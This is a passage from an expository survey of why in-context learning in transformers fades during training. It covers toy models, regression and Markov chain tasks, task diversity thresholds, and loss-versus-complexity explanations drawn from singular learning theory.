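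The constant μ₁, set to 0.1, gives CIWL an advantage in the long run. Perfect in-context learning has a loss of 0, which leaves the product at 0.1 times the CIWL loss, while perfect CIWL brings the product to 0.

The last term, with α also set to 0.1, represents the competition. It is 0 only if a or d is 0, so it penalizes the network for keeping both kinds of first-layer attention.

Finally, CIWL is slower to learn because the vector d has 160 numbers, while a, b and c have 20 each.

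A simplified calculation shows why this produces a rise and a fall. Suppose b and c have already reached their targets, and the terms are scaled so that each strategy's loss is 1 when its own vector is zero and 0 when that vector matches its target. The term ‖a⊗d‖² is then 1 when both vectors match their targets.

| Stage | Size of a | Size of d | ICL loss | CIWL loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
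| Neither strategy | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| In-context learning only | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Mixture | 64% | 71% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| CIWL only | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model learns a first, which is quick and removes most of the loss. The remaining loss comes from μ₁, which weakly pushes d to grow. As d grows, the CIWL loss shrinks. This loss multiplies the in-context learning loss, so the total loss depends less on errors in a. Meanwhile, the competition term pushes a towards 0, and eventually nothing opposes it. The in-context learning loss then rises again while the total loss continues to fall.

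In the full simulation, the in-context learning loss dropped sharply and then rose again. Most of 12 random starts gave this pattern, but in a few the vectors never left the initial plateau. Just as in-context learning was nearly complete, CIWL got slightly worse before it improved, which the researchers had not designed the simulation to do. They then found the same small setback in the transformer's loss curves. They could only speculate about its cause, but they considered the match evidence for the model.

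The toy model shows that shared parts, a speed difference, competition and a long-run advantage are together enough to produce a transient ability. It does not explain where the advantage comes from, because the researchers added μ₁ by hand. The strategy with the advantage can vary with the task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports the usual shift from in-context to in-weights learning on Omniglot, but the opposite shift on a task of predicting points on a sine curve.

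### Making the context example identical to the query

Setting μ₁ to 0 in the toy model stopped in-context learning, the faster strategy, from fading. Once in-context learning was complete, the product was 0, so nothing pushed d to grow and the competition term drove d to 0. This result suggested that in-context learning might persist in a real network if the data made it as accurate as CIWL in the long run.

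The researchers suspected that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because of how it finds the label. CIWL matches the query drawing to a label that never changes, while in-context learning matches it to another drawing of the same character, which can be any of 20 and varies between sequences. To remove this difficulty, they replaced the matching context drawing with an exact copy of the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so CIWL was no easier or harder than before.

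In the small network, this change to the drawings made in-context learning last. Accuracy on the Flip test rose to about 100 per cent and stayed there for 20 million sequences, whereas in the ordinary run it had fallen to 0 by then. This supports part of the 2023 conjecture that in-context learning loses because it has to match inexact examples. It does not show that softmax is the cause, since the attention formula stayed the same.

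The persistent ability may also be narrower than the one that faded. A network can solve the modified training data by finding an identical picture, which is easier than recognizing a character in someone else's handwriting. Repetition does seem to favour in-context learning more generally. *Contrast Matters* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which repeating items within the context made it develop faster. It also argues that contrast between the examples matters, because it distinguishes in-context learning from indiscriminate copying of labels.

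The researchers repeated the test in a network like those used in 2023, with 12 layers, MLPs and eight labeled drawings in each context, three of which were exact copies of the query. Accuracy on the Flip test showed no sign of declining over about 400 million sequences. However, larger networks lose in-context learning much more slowly, and the ordinary run used for comparison had not fully lost it by then either. At 32 sequences per step, 400 million sequences is about 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the length of the longest runs in 2023. Exact copies prevented the decline that had begun in the comparison run, but a later decline is still possible.

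Changing the network can also reduce the competition. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) proposes CoQE, an architecture that represents the context and the query in separate spaces. On few-shot image classification, its in-context accuracy rose quickly, dipped slightly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and then recovered, and it kept both in-context and in-weight learning at higher levels than a standard transformer did. The L2 penalty that had preserved in-context learning in 2023 did worse than the standard transformer here. However, the comparison covered only 100,000 steps, and the most favourable setting in the experiments of Chan and colleagues showed no fading even after 500,000.

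## Regression and Markov chain tasks where general rules give way to memorized ones

In the toy model of coopetition, memorization dominates in the long run only because the researchers gave it an advantage by hand. For some tasks, researchers can calculate the advantage. They write down the best possible general rule and the best possible use of memorized tasks, then measure which of the two a network resembles at each checkpoint. The most studied tasks of this kind are linear regression and predicting random sequences called Markov chains. In both, a network trained on a moderate number of tasks first learns the general rule and later loses it.

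### The regression task and its two ideal predictors

In in-context linear regression, a task is a hidden list of D numbers, t, that works like a slope. A sequence contains K input-output pairs. Each input x is a list of D numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its output is y = t·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The product t·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The network predicts each output from its input and the earlier pairs, and the training loss is the average squared error over all K predictions.

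In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a fixed set of M tasks drawn at random from a normal distribution. Each training sequence used one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise, so the network saw the same tasks repeatedly but never the same sequence twice. They tested it on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

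The researchers compared the network with two ideal predictors. Both estimate the hidden task from the context and multiply the estimate by the new input, but they make different assumptions about which tasks are possible.

Ridge regression assumes that any list of numbers could be the task, with values near zero more likely than large ones. Its estimate is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, one per row, y holds the example outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with an added term, σ²I, that pulls the estimate towards zero, and pulls harder when the data is noisier. If the training data contained unlimited tasks, no predictor would have a lower expected error.

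The other predictor assumes that the task must be one of the M known ones. Its name is the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE, and its estimate is a weighted average of the known tasks:

t̂ = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w_M t_M, where w_m is proportional to exp(−E_m / 2σ²)

Here E_m is the total squared error of task m's predictions on the examples so far, and the weights add up to 1. A known task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. dMMSE is the memorizing solution, and ridge is the generalizing one. When the training data contains M tasks, dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss.

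Suppose D = 1, the known tasks are the slopes +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.125, and the context contains one example with x = 1. The ridge estimate is then y / 1.125.

| True task | Output seen at x = 1 | Ridge estimate | dMMSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, slope 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Known task, slope +1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the slope +1 misses the output by 0.7 and the slope −1 by 1.3, so the squared errors are 0.49 and 1.69. Dividing them by 2σ² = 0.25 and taking the exponential of the negatives gives 0.141 and 0.0012, so the slope +1 gets about 99.2 per cent of the weight. The estimate is 0.992 − 0.008, or about 0.98. More examples from the new task would not help, because dMMSE only averages these two slopes and 0.3 is closer to +1 than to −1. Ridge would get closer to 0.3 with every example.

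In the second row, dMMSE is more accurate than ridge, and noise increases its advantage. If the output varies around 1 with the stated variance, the average squared error is about 0.11 for ridge and less than 0.01 for dMMSE. A network that trains on only these two slopes can therefore always lower its loss by moving from ridge to dMMSE.

The advantage shrinks as M grows, because the known tasks cover the possibilities more densely and the two estimates converge, but it never disappears for a finite M. It also shrinks as the context gets longer, because a long context identifies the task so well that both predictors give nearly the same answer. The predictors differ most when the context has fewer examples than the task has parameters.

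### How many tasks it takes for the general rule to last

Raventós and colleagues used tasks with 8 numbers, sequences of 16 pairs and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main network was a transformer with 8 layers and an embedding width of 128, trained for 500,000 steps. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like dMMSE, performing nearly optimally on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved from dMMSE towards ridge. It then did much better on new tasks than dMMSE would have done, but its training loss stayed above the minimum.

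Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training sequences per task, either with larger batches or with more steps, and both had the same effect. More training made the network's predictions less like those of ridge regression when there were up to 16,384 tasks, and more like them when there were 32,768 or more. The researchers call the dividing line the task diversity threshold. Additional data from the same tasks makes the network worse at solving new tasks below this threshold and better above it.

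A network above the threshold might have memorized its training tasks imprecisely, which would make it look more general than it is. To check, the researchers blurred dMMSE by replacing each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this blurred version. The researchers also tested tasks between two training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as dMMSE midway between the two, while one trained on 32,768 tasks did as well as ridge regression at every point between them.

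The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. For a smaller network, with 4 layers and a width of 64, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Widening or deepening that network raised the threshold, evidently because the extra capacity made memorization easier. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold, but the resulting networks performed worse. The L2 penalty in the 2023 image experiments had a similar drawback. Each doubling of the task vector's length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then to 32, roughly doubled the threshold.

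Below the threshold, the distance between the smaller network's predictions and those of ridge fell early in training, then rose as the network approached dMMSE. With up to about 1,000 tasks, the step at which the distance was smallest was proportional to M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks made the minimum occur about 1.9 times as late. Above the threshold, the distance kept falling in runs of 2 million steps.

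Also in June 2023, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal described the decline in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* and called it forgetting. Their transformers, trained on a limited set of tasks, generalized to a much larger set early in training and later lost this ability. The early generalization was unexpected because they had found that large transformers usually match the ideal predictor for their training data, even when the data mixes different families of functions. For a limited set of tasks, that predictor is dMMSE.

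### Following networks from one rule to the other

Carroll and colleagues named this decline "transient ridge" and studied it in a transformer with 2 layers and 2.65 million weights. They trained the model at 24 levels of task diversity, from a single task to an unlimited supply, with a noise variance of 0.125 and no weight decay. Every run started from the same weights, and each larger set of tasks contained all the smaller ones, so the runs differed in little besides the number of tasks. Each run lasted 150,000 steps and used about 154 million sequences.

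With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. With 6 or 8 tasks, it fell only partway before rising. With 182 or 256 tasks, it rose only partway, and the final networks were between the two predictors. From 362 tasks upwards, the final networks behaved like ridge.

| Training tasks | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Final behaviour |
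|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,860 | dMMSE |
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 4,096 | 150,000 | Ridge |

With 128 tasks, the checkpoint that did best on new tasks came within the first tenth of the run. With 512 tasks, it came at step 34,400, but the network stayed close to ridge regression afterwards, so any later decline was small. The step numbers are hard to compare with those of other studies because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was rising until step 50,000.

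The threshold here is far lower than in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. Networks above it kept the general rule, and lack of exposure to the tasks can't explain why. The network trained on 362 tasks saw about 424,000 sequences from each and still behaved almost as if the supply of tasks were unlimited. Carroll and colleagues considered limited capacity, too little training and a declining ability to learn as possible reasons, but reached no firm conclusion.

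To compare the runs, the researchers gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all from a task that was in every run's training set, and recorded the 16 predictions for each sequence. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, to reduce the 8,192 numbers for each checkpoint to a point on a two-dimensional map. Each run traced a path on this map.

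The horizontal direction on this map mostly tracked how well a network had learned the shared task. The vertical direction matched the difference between ridge and dMMSE, even though the analysis used only the networks' outputs. The researchers added these two ideal predictors to the map. Networks trained on few tasks moved straight to dMMSE. With more tasks, their paths bent further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE. Above the threshold number of tasks, the networks moved to ridge and stayed there.

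Such maps can mislead because this method can produce smooth curves with turning points even from a random path. The two directions here also captured only 27.5 per cent of the variation. The researchers relied on the bends because they coincided with the lowest error on new tasks, which they had measured separately. All the main runs shared one set of starting weights, so they do not show how much the exact ranges would vary with a different start. Carroll and colleagues attribute the detour to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity, and support this with measurements of complexity in the final networks.

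### Markov chains and four strategies

A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The transition matrix, a table of these probabilities, describes the chain completely. A network that reads a sequence of states can count how often each state has appeared (one-point statistics, or unigram counts) and how often each state has directly followed each state, including itself (two-point statistics, or bigram counts). The sequences ABABABAB and AAAABBBB have the same one-point statistics but different two-point statistics, because the first switches state at every step and the second switches only once.

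Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 512 states, each generated by one of a fixed set of Markov chains. The set contained between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states each, and its size plays the same role as M in the regression task. They found that four strategies account for the network's predictions. An inference strategy estimates the probabilities from the context alone, while a retrieval strategy uses the context to identify which known chain is probably producing the sequence. There are four strategies because each of these two can use either unigram or bigram counts.

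Unigram inference gives each state a probability equal to its share of the context. Bigram inference looks only at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state:

P(next state is j) = (1 + n_ij) / (k + n_i)

Here i is the current state, n_ij is the number of times j has followed i, n_i is the number of times any state has followed i, and k is the number of states. The added 1 and k keep the estimate reasonable when there is little data.

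Retrieval averages the transition matrices of the known chains, weighting each chain in proportion to the probability that it would have produced the context. Unigram retrieval calculates this probability from how often the chain visits each state in the long run, and bigram retrieval calculates it from the transitions. The weighted average has the same form as dMMSE.

In an invented example, a network has learned two Markov chains with the states A and B. At every step, one switches state with probability 0.9, and the other stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The context is A B A B A B A.

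| Strategy | Calculation | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 3 of the 7 states are B | 0.43 |
| Unigram retrieval | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so each gets half the weight | 0.50 |
| Bigram inference | (1 + 3) / (2 + 3) | 0.80 |
| Bigram retrieval | Nearly all the weight goes to the switching chain | 0.90 |

If the switching chain produced the context, bigram retrieval gives the exact probability after seven states. But the sequence could come from a new chain that switches with a probability of 0.6. If 30 of 50 transitions have been switches, half of them from each state, bigram inference gives a switching probability of 16/27, or 0.59. Bigram retrieval gives 0.90, because these transitions are about 3.5 billion times more probable under the switching chain than under the other known chain.

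Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. They shuffled the states in the context, which preserves the unigram counts but destroys the bigram information, and measured how much the predictions changed. They also gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the chains it had trained on than to an equal number of random ones. Predictions closer to the training chains suggest retrieval.

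Networks trained on few chains ended up using retrieval, and those trained on many ended up using inference. With an intermediate number of chains, the network started with retrieval, switched to inference and then slowly returned to retrieval. With 128 chains, the error on both known and new chains dropped at about step 600, when an induction head formed. The error on new chains then rose again, while the error on known chains did not.

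The researchers then modeled each checkpoint's predictions as a weighted mixture of the four strategies. They chose the weights using only sequences from the training chains, and the mixture fit almost perfectly. With 64 chains, the weight of bigram inference grew at first, but from about step 1,000 bigram retrieval slowly replaced it. The same weights also predicted the rise and fall of performance on new chains. The shift was not visible in the loss on the training chains, which fell smoothly throughout.

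A good fit to a network's outputs does not prove that the network contains the four strategies as separate parts, but Park and colleagues found some internal evidence for the account. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from MLP neurons once the network had returned to retrieval, but not while it used bigram inference.

Whether bigram inference appeared also depended on the network's width and the number of states per chain. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains for bigram inference to appear, and Park and colleagues infer that a wider network memorizes faster. With only two states per chain, the transition matrices were so easy to memorize that bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

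### The order of stages when there is nothing to memorize

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, drew a new Markov chain for every training sequence, so the networks could not solve the task by memorizing chains. The chains mostly had two or three states, and the networks had two attention layers and no MLPs. The networks first gave every state the same probability, then used unigram inference for a while, and then switched abruptly to bigram inference, which is close to optimal for this task.

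The circuit behind the final stage is a statistical induction head. It counts what followed every earlier occurrence of the current item and turns the counts into probabilities, whereas an ordinary induction head copies what followed one earlier occurrence.

The unigram stage may slow learning down. When the researchers changed the distribution of chains so that unigram counts were useless, the networks reached the bigram solution faster, even when tested on the original chains. The opposite seems to have happened in the image-label task, where components built for the final strategy helped the temporary one appear.

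Carroll and colleagues list this study among the examples of temporary structure, and unigram inference does appear and then fade. Its loss does no harm, because bigram inference performs better on both known and new chains. The harmful change happens only when the number of chains is limited, because retrieval can then outperform bigram inference on the training data while doing worse on all other data.

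### Separate circuits and two thresholds

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reproduced the four strategies of Park and colleagues in a two-layer network. To find the circuit behind each, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Bigram inference used a statistical induction head, as expected. Bigram retrieval used a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head.

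In this circuit, the first attention layer collects the previous state at every position, as in an induction head. The first MLP layer then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers. The second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence instead of matching states, producing a summary called a task vector. The second MLP layer combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one.

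The researchers confirmed the task vector's role by taking the vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserting it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's transition matrix.

The network's learning depended on the number of chains. Below about 94, it went from unigram inference to unigram retrieval and then gradually to bigram retrieval, and never acquired the general bigram rule. Above 94, it learned bigram inference abruptly. This ability faded only if there were fewer than roughly 7,000 chains, in which case the network later moved on to bigram retrieval.

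The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Bigram inference takes the same time to appear regardless of the number of chains, but memorization takes longer when there are more chains to store. At 94 chains, the two are so closely matched that the random initialization decided the outcome. Some of 64 runs acquired bigram inference early, while others still had not after 50,000 steps. Slowing the part of training that builds the induction head's first layer roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the chain's identity directly, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold.

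The upper threshold seems to reflect how much the network can store. As the number of chains approached 7,000, the time between when bigram inference appeared and when it was replaced roughly quadrupled each time the remaining distance to the threshold halved. In a reduced model of the task recognition head, the second MLP layer, which turns the task vector into probabilities, was the main bottleneck. Removing one of its hidden layers cut the threshold by a factor of ten. The first MLP layer made little difference.

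Memorization also becomes partial well before the upper threshold. When trained on up to about 256 chains, the network eventually memorizes nearly all of them, but the memorized share falls steadily as the number of chains grows. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains, which roughly agrees with the estimate of 7,000 from the timing. A fully trained network with a few thousand chains may therefore use stored transition matrices for some and a general method for others, which would appear as a mild decline in an average score.

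Both figures for the upper threshold are extrapolations. The loss was still falling slowly in the runs with many chains, so it is unclear whether those networks would never memorize or would just need far longer. The task recognition head can also generalize in principle. In the reduced model, with enough chains and a large enough task vector, it came close to the ideal general rule without an induction head. Finding this circuit in a network therefore doesn't prove that the network has memorized its training chains.

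### How these tasks compare with image labels

The same pattern may extend to arithmetic. In *Learning to grok* (2024), each task is a rule of the form z = ax + by mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. For example, with a = 2, b = 3 and p = 7, the inputs x = 4 and y = 5 give 23, which leaves a remainder of 2. The network must infer a and b from examples in the context. It first solves the tasks it trained on and, if there are enough of them, later generalizes to new ones, as is typical of grokking. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless list this setting among those where a generalizing solution gives way to memorization.

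*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses the same pair of ideal predictors for regression, classification and a simpler task of drawing balls from urns. This approach also fits Markov chains.

Regression differs from the image-label task of Singh and colleagues, where the labels are fixed and a network could in principle answer without any context. In regression, the same input has a different output in every task, so even a network that has memorized the training tasks must read the examples to find out which task it faces. This solution most resembles context-constrained in-weights learning in the image experiments, which also needs the context to select among stored answers. A test in regression therefore has to include new tasks, because checking only whether the network uses its context would miss the fading.

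In regression and Markov chains, the reason memorization ends up with the lower loss is also clearer than with images, where the researchers had to conjecture. A short context never identifies a regression or Markov chain task with certainty, so knowing the list of possible tasks always helps.

The circuits also change in different layers. In the small image-label network, the second layer stays the same while the first layer changes what it attends to. In the Markov chain network, the first layer continues to collect the previous state while the second layer changes from matching to averaging. The two strategies share components in both networks, but a stable second layer is not a general feature of fading.

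Network width also had opposite effects in different experiments. Wider networks kept in-context learning longer in the 2023 image experiments, but extra width favoured memorization in the Markov chain experiments of Park and colleagues. Width may both reduce interference between the strategies and add room for stored tasks, and which effect is stronger could depend on how much there is to store.

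*Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a workshop abstract about a mixture of Markov chains, concludes that any generalizing solution can fade if gradient descent can reach a better one that fits the training data narrowly. The existence of a better narrow solution is not enough. In regression, one exists for every finite number of tasks, yet networks trained on more tasks than the threshold kept using ridge regression throughout training.

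## Explanation by loss and complexity

In the regression and Markov chain tasks, the lower training loss of memorization explains why networks end up memorizing, but not why they learn the general rule first. Panwar and colleagues suggested that networks are biased towards simple solutions, but a fixed bias does not explain why a network would later abandon the simple solution. Carroll and colleagues combined the two ideas by letting the balance between simplicity and accuracy change during training. Simplicity counts for more early on, so the network adopts a simple solution with a somewhat higher loss. As accuracy comes to count for more, the network moves to a complex solution with a lower loss.

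The idea comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights work equally well.

### The free energy formula

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, an idealized procedure that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. It starts with a prior probability for each setting and raises the probability of settings that fit the data. After n training examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n × ℓ(w)), where ℓ(w) is the average loss on those examples.

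A solution is a region of similar settings, so its total probability depends on how well its best setting fits and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. Watanabe's formula approximates the negative logarithm of this total, called the free energy:

F ≈ n × ℓ + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the loss of the solution, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior.

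The second term reflects how quickly the region of good settings shrinks. After n examples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much of their probability, and the volume of that region falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^λ. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w². The settings with a loss below 1/n span a width proportional to 1/n^0.5, so λ is 0.5. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, the width is proportional to 1/n^0.25 and λ is 0.25. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

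In an ordinary statistical model without such flat directions, λ is half the number of weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in this theory, a simple solution is one with a small λ, not one with few weights. Two solutions in the same network can therefore differ in complexity.

To find when the preferred solution changes, let the simple solution have a loss that is higher by a and the complex solution an LLC that is higher by b. The loss term then favours the complex solution by a × n, and the complexity term favours the simple one by b × log n. The two are equal when

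n / log n = b / a

The next table uses invented gaps of a = 0.01 and b = 20.

| Training examples (n) | Advantage of the complex solution (0.01 × n) | Advantage of the simple solution (20 × log n) | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | Complex |

Halving the loss gap to 0.005 moves the change to about n = 42,600, more than double the earlier value, because log n also grows. Doubling the LLC gap to 40 instead has the same effect.

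The formula predicts an abrupt change. With the gaps in the table, the complex solution is about 7 times as probable as the simple one at n = 20,000 and about 57,000 times as probable at n = 21,000. In real networks the ability usually fades far more gradually, so Carroll and colleagues used the formula only to predict the order of events.

They expected three patterns in the regression task. With few training tasks, the memorizing solution (dMMSE) should have a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression, so the network should learn it directly. With an intermediate number, dMMSE should have the lower loss but the higher LLC, so the network should approach ridge first and later move to dMMSE. With many tasks, the loss gap should be so small and the LLC gap so large that the network still uses ridge when the run ends.

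### Measuring the complexity of trained networks

These patterns match the transient ridge experiment, but Carroll and colleagues already knew its broad outcome. A stronger check is whether the losses and LLCs of the two solutions change with the number of tasks as the explanation requires. They could calculate the losses directly from the ideal predictors, and the gap between them shrank as the number of tasks grew.

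The LLC is harder to obtain, because it depends on the network that implements a solution, so the ideal predictors have no LLC of their own. The researchers measured it in fully trained networks, using

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at the trained weights)

where nβ is a constant that they set to 30. If the loss rises by an average of 0.5 at nearby weights, the estimate is 15. To sample nearby weights, they started from the trained network and took many small steps. Each step followed the gradient to a lower loss, pulled the weights slightly back towards the starting point and added random noise. They ran eight such walks of 4,000 steps for each network and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

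The researchers took the LLC of a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks as the LLC of ridge. Networks trained on many tasks had nearly the same LLC. As the explanation requires, the LLC of networks that ended up behaving like dMMSE was below the ridge value when there were few tasks, rose with the number of tasks, and exceeded the ridge value from about the point where transient ridge begins.

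However, the LLC of the dMMSE networks stopped rising above 32 tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and they suggest that these networks may have learned only an incomplete version of dMMSE. The wait before ridge faded kept growing up to 128 tasks. Rising complexity cannot explain the increase above 32, but the shrinking loss gap still could.

The estimates also have two weaknesses. The walks from some networks trained on few tasks had not settled by the end, and these are the networks that represent dMMSE. Above the threshold, no network ended up at dMMSE, so the researchers could not measure its complexity there. The claim that memorizing many tasks is much more complex is therefore untested in the range where it matters most.

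Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training. In some runs with a moderate number of tasks, it spiked around the step where error on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the network were moving from a simple solution to a complex one. In runs closer to the threshold, the spike was weaker or absent. A decline in the LLC that occurred in every run may have hidden it.

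This decline is evidence against the idea that training always increases complexity. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports it in a smaller regression transformer with an unlimited supply of tasks. The LLC rose by about 149 between steps 1,000 and 40,000, while the network learned to use its context. It then fell by about 56 over the next 280,000 steps, although the loss was still falling slightly. During this fall in the LLC, the network got worse at very rare tasks with unusually large slopes and specialized in typical ones.

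An ability therefore faded while complexity fell. The free energy formula cannot explain this, because a solution with a lower loss and a lower LLC should be more probable from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not cover changes that reduce complexity, such as grokking, though they think the smaller terms in the formula might account for them.

### Predicting a network's outputs with three fitted numbers

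Carroll and colleagues made only qualitative predictions. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a complexity measure that applies to the ideal predictors themselves, so they could predict what a network would output at each checkpoint.

They trained small transformers on three kinds of task. In the simplest, called balls and urns, an urn contains balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network sees a sequence of random draws, with each ball returned before the next draw, and predicts the type of the next ball. Each training set contains a fixed number of urns, from 4 to 4,096, and each sequence comes from one of them. The second task is linear regression, much as in the earlier experiments. In the third, the network sees noisy items with binary labels and must label another noisy copy of one of them.

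Each task again has an ideal memorizing predictor and an ideal generalizing one. Suppose the balls are red or blue, the training set has one urn with 80 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, and the first three draws are red, red and blue. The generalizing predictor adds one to each count and gives red a probability of 3/5, or 0.60. These draws are four times as probable from the first urn as from the second, so the memorizing predictor weights the urns 0.8 and 0.2 and gives red a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

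Generalization was transient in all three tasks when the number of training tasks was moderate. In the balls and urns task, the network has one layer and never forms an induction head, so the fading there cannot come from an induction head's difficulty in matching inexact examples, the explanation Singh and colleagues had proposed for images.

Wurgaft and colleagues then modeled a network as a Bayesian learner that is unsure which of the two predictors to use. Its output is a weighted average of theirs. The weight of the memorizing predictor is 1 / (1 + exp(−η)), with

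η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training loss is than the generalizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimated these complexities by writing each predictor as a short program, compressing it together with any data it needs, such as a table of the known urns, and measuring the size of the compressed file.

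The three remaining numbers are fitted to the network's outputs. γ scales the influence of the loss, β controls the penalty on complexity, and α describes how inefficiently the network learns from additional steps. If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence. The complexity term dominates when N is small, so the generalizing predictor gets most of the weight, and the loss term dominates when N is large. The complexity penalty is constant here and grows with log n in the free energy formula, but both formulas produce a crossover.

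The researchers varied the context length, task size and MLP width. For each of the 72 combinations, they trained networks at 11 levels of task diversity and fitted three numbers to 80 per cent of the results, keeping the rest for testing. The predictions were close to the networks' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97 in regression (1 would be perfect), a rank correlation of 0.97 in balls and urns and an agreement score of 0.92 in classification. Fitting three numbers to a whole set of runs is a much harder test than the one used by Park and colleagues, who fitted separate mixture weights at every checkpoint.

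The fit covers only sequences from the training tasks, not the new tasks on which fading shows up most clearly. The test cases came from the same grid of step and task counts as the fitted ones, so they mostly show that the model can interpolate between known results. In three classification settings, the researchers also had to multiply the complexity of the generalizing program by 5 to get a good fit.

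They also left out the earliest part of training, because at N = 0 the formula implies that an untrained network already generalizes. The model therefore starts from a preference for the simpler predictor and does not show how a network acquires it.

### Longer waits and wider layers

Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N\* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1 / (1−α))

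More tasks increase the complexity gap and shrink the loss gap, and the exponent magnifies both effects. If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so halving the loss gap quadruples the wait. In the free energy example, halving the loss gap only slightly more than doubled the wait.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the prediction that the wait grows faster than the number of tasks. They trained balls-and-urns networks for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million steps with 256 and 10 million steps with 512, gradually lowering the learning rate, which brought the networks closer to the predicted path. The wait did grow faster than linearly, but the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than expected.

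Networks with wider MLP layers memorized more, as Park and colleagues also found. The model fits this with a β that falls exponentially as width increases. The penalty for complexity may therefore be smaller in larger networks. But the researchers fitted β separately at each width, so the result describes the effect of width but doesn't predict it.

### Gradient descent and Bayesian inference

Both accounts treat training as Bayesian inference, but networks train by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* notes that singular learning theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to stages in ordinary training is a conjecture. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats the optimizer's path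 as an idealized Bayesian process and then checks the resulting predictions in real networks. The Bayesian model is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but a successful prediction does not show that the network's training involves the same trade-off between loss and complexity.

A Bayesian learner assigns probability to every setting of the weights at once, so it can shift probability from one solution to a distant one as soon as the second has a lower free energy. Gradient descent has to reach the second solution through small changes, so it may be slow to find a solution that is better in every respect, or may never find it. The number of training steps is only a stand-in for n, and a step late in training may count for less than an early one.

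The preference for simple solutions has some theoretical support. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that a noisy form of gradient descent drifts towards flatter regions, where more directions leave the loss unchanged, and that the pull becomes very strong close to them. This result concerns movement among solutions with the same loss, so it does not explain why a network would stay for a while at a solution with a higher loss.

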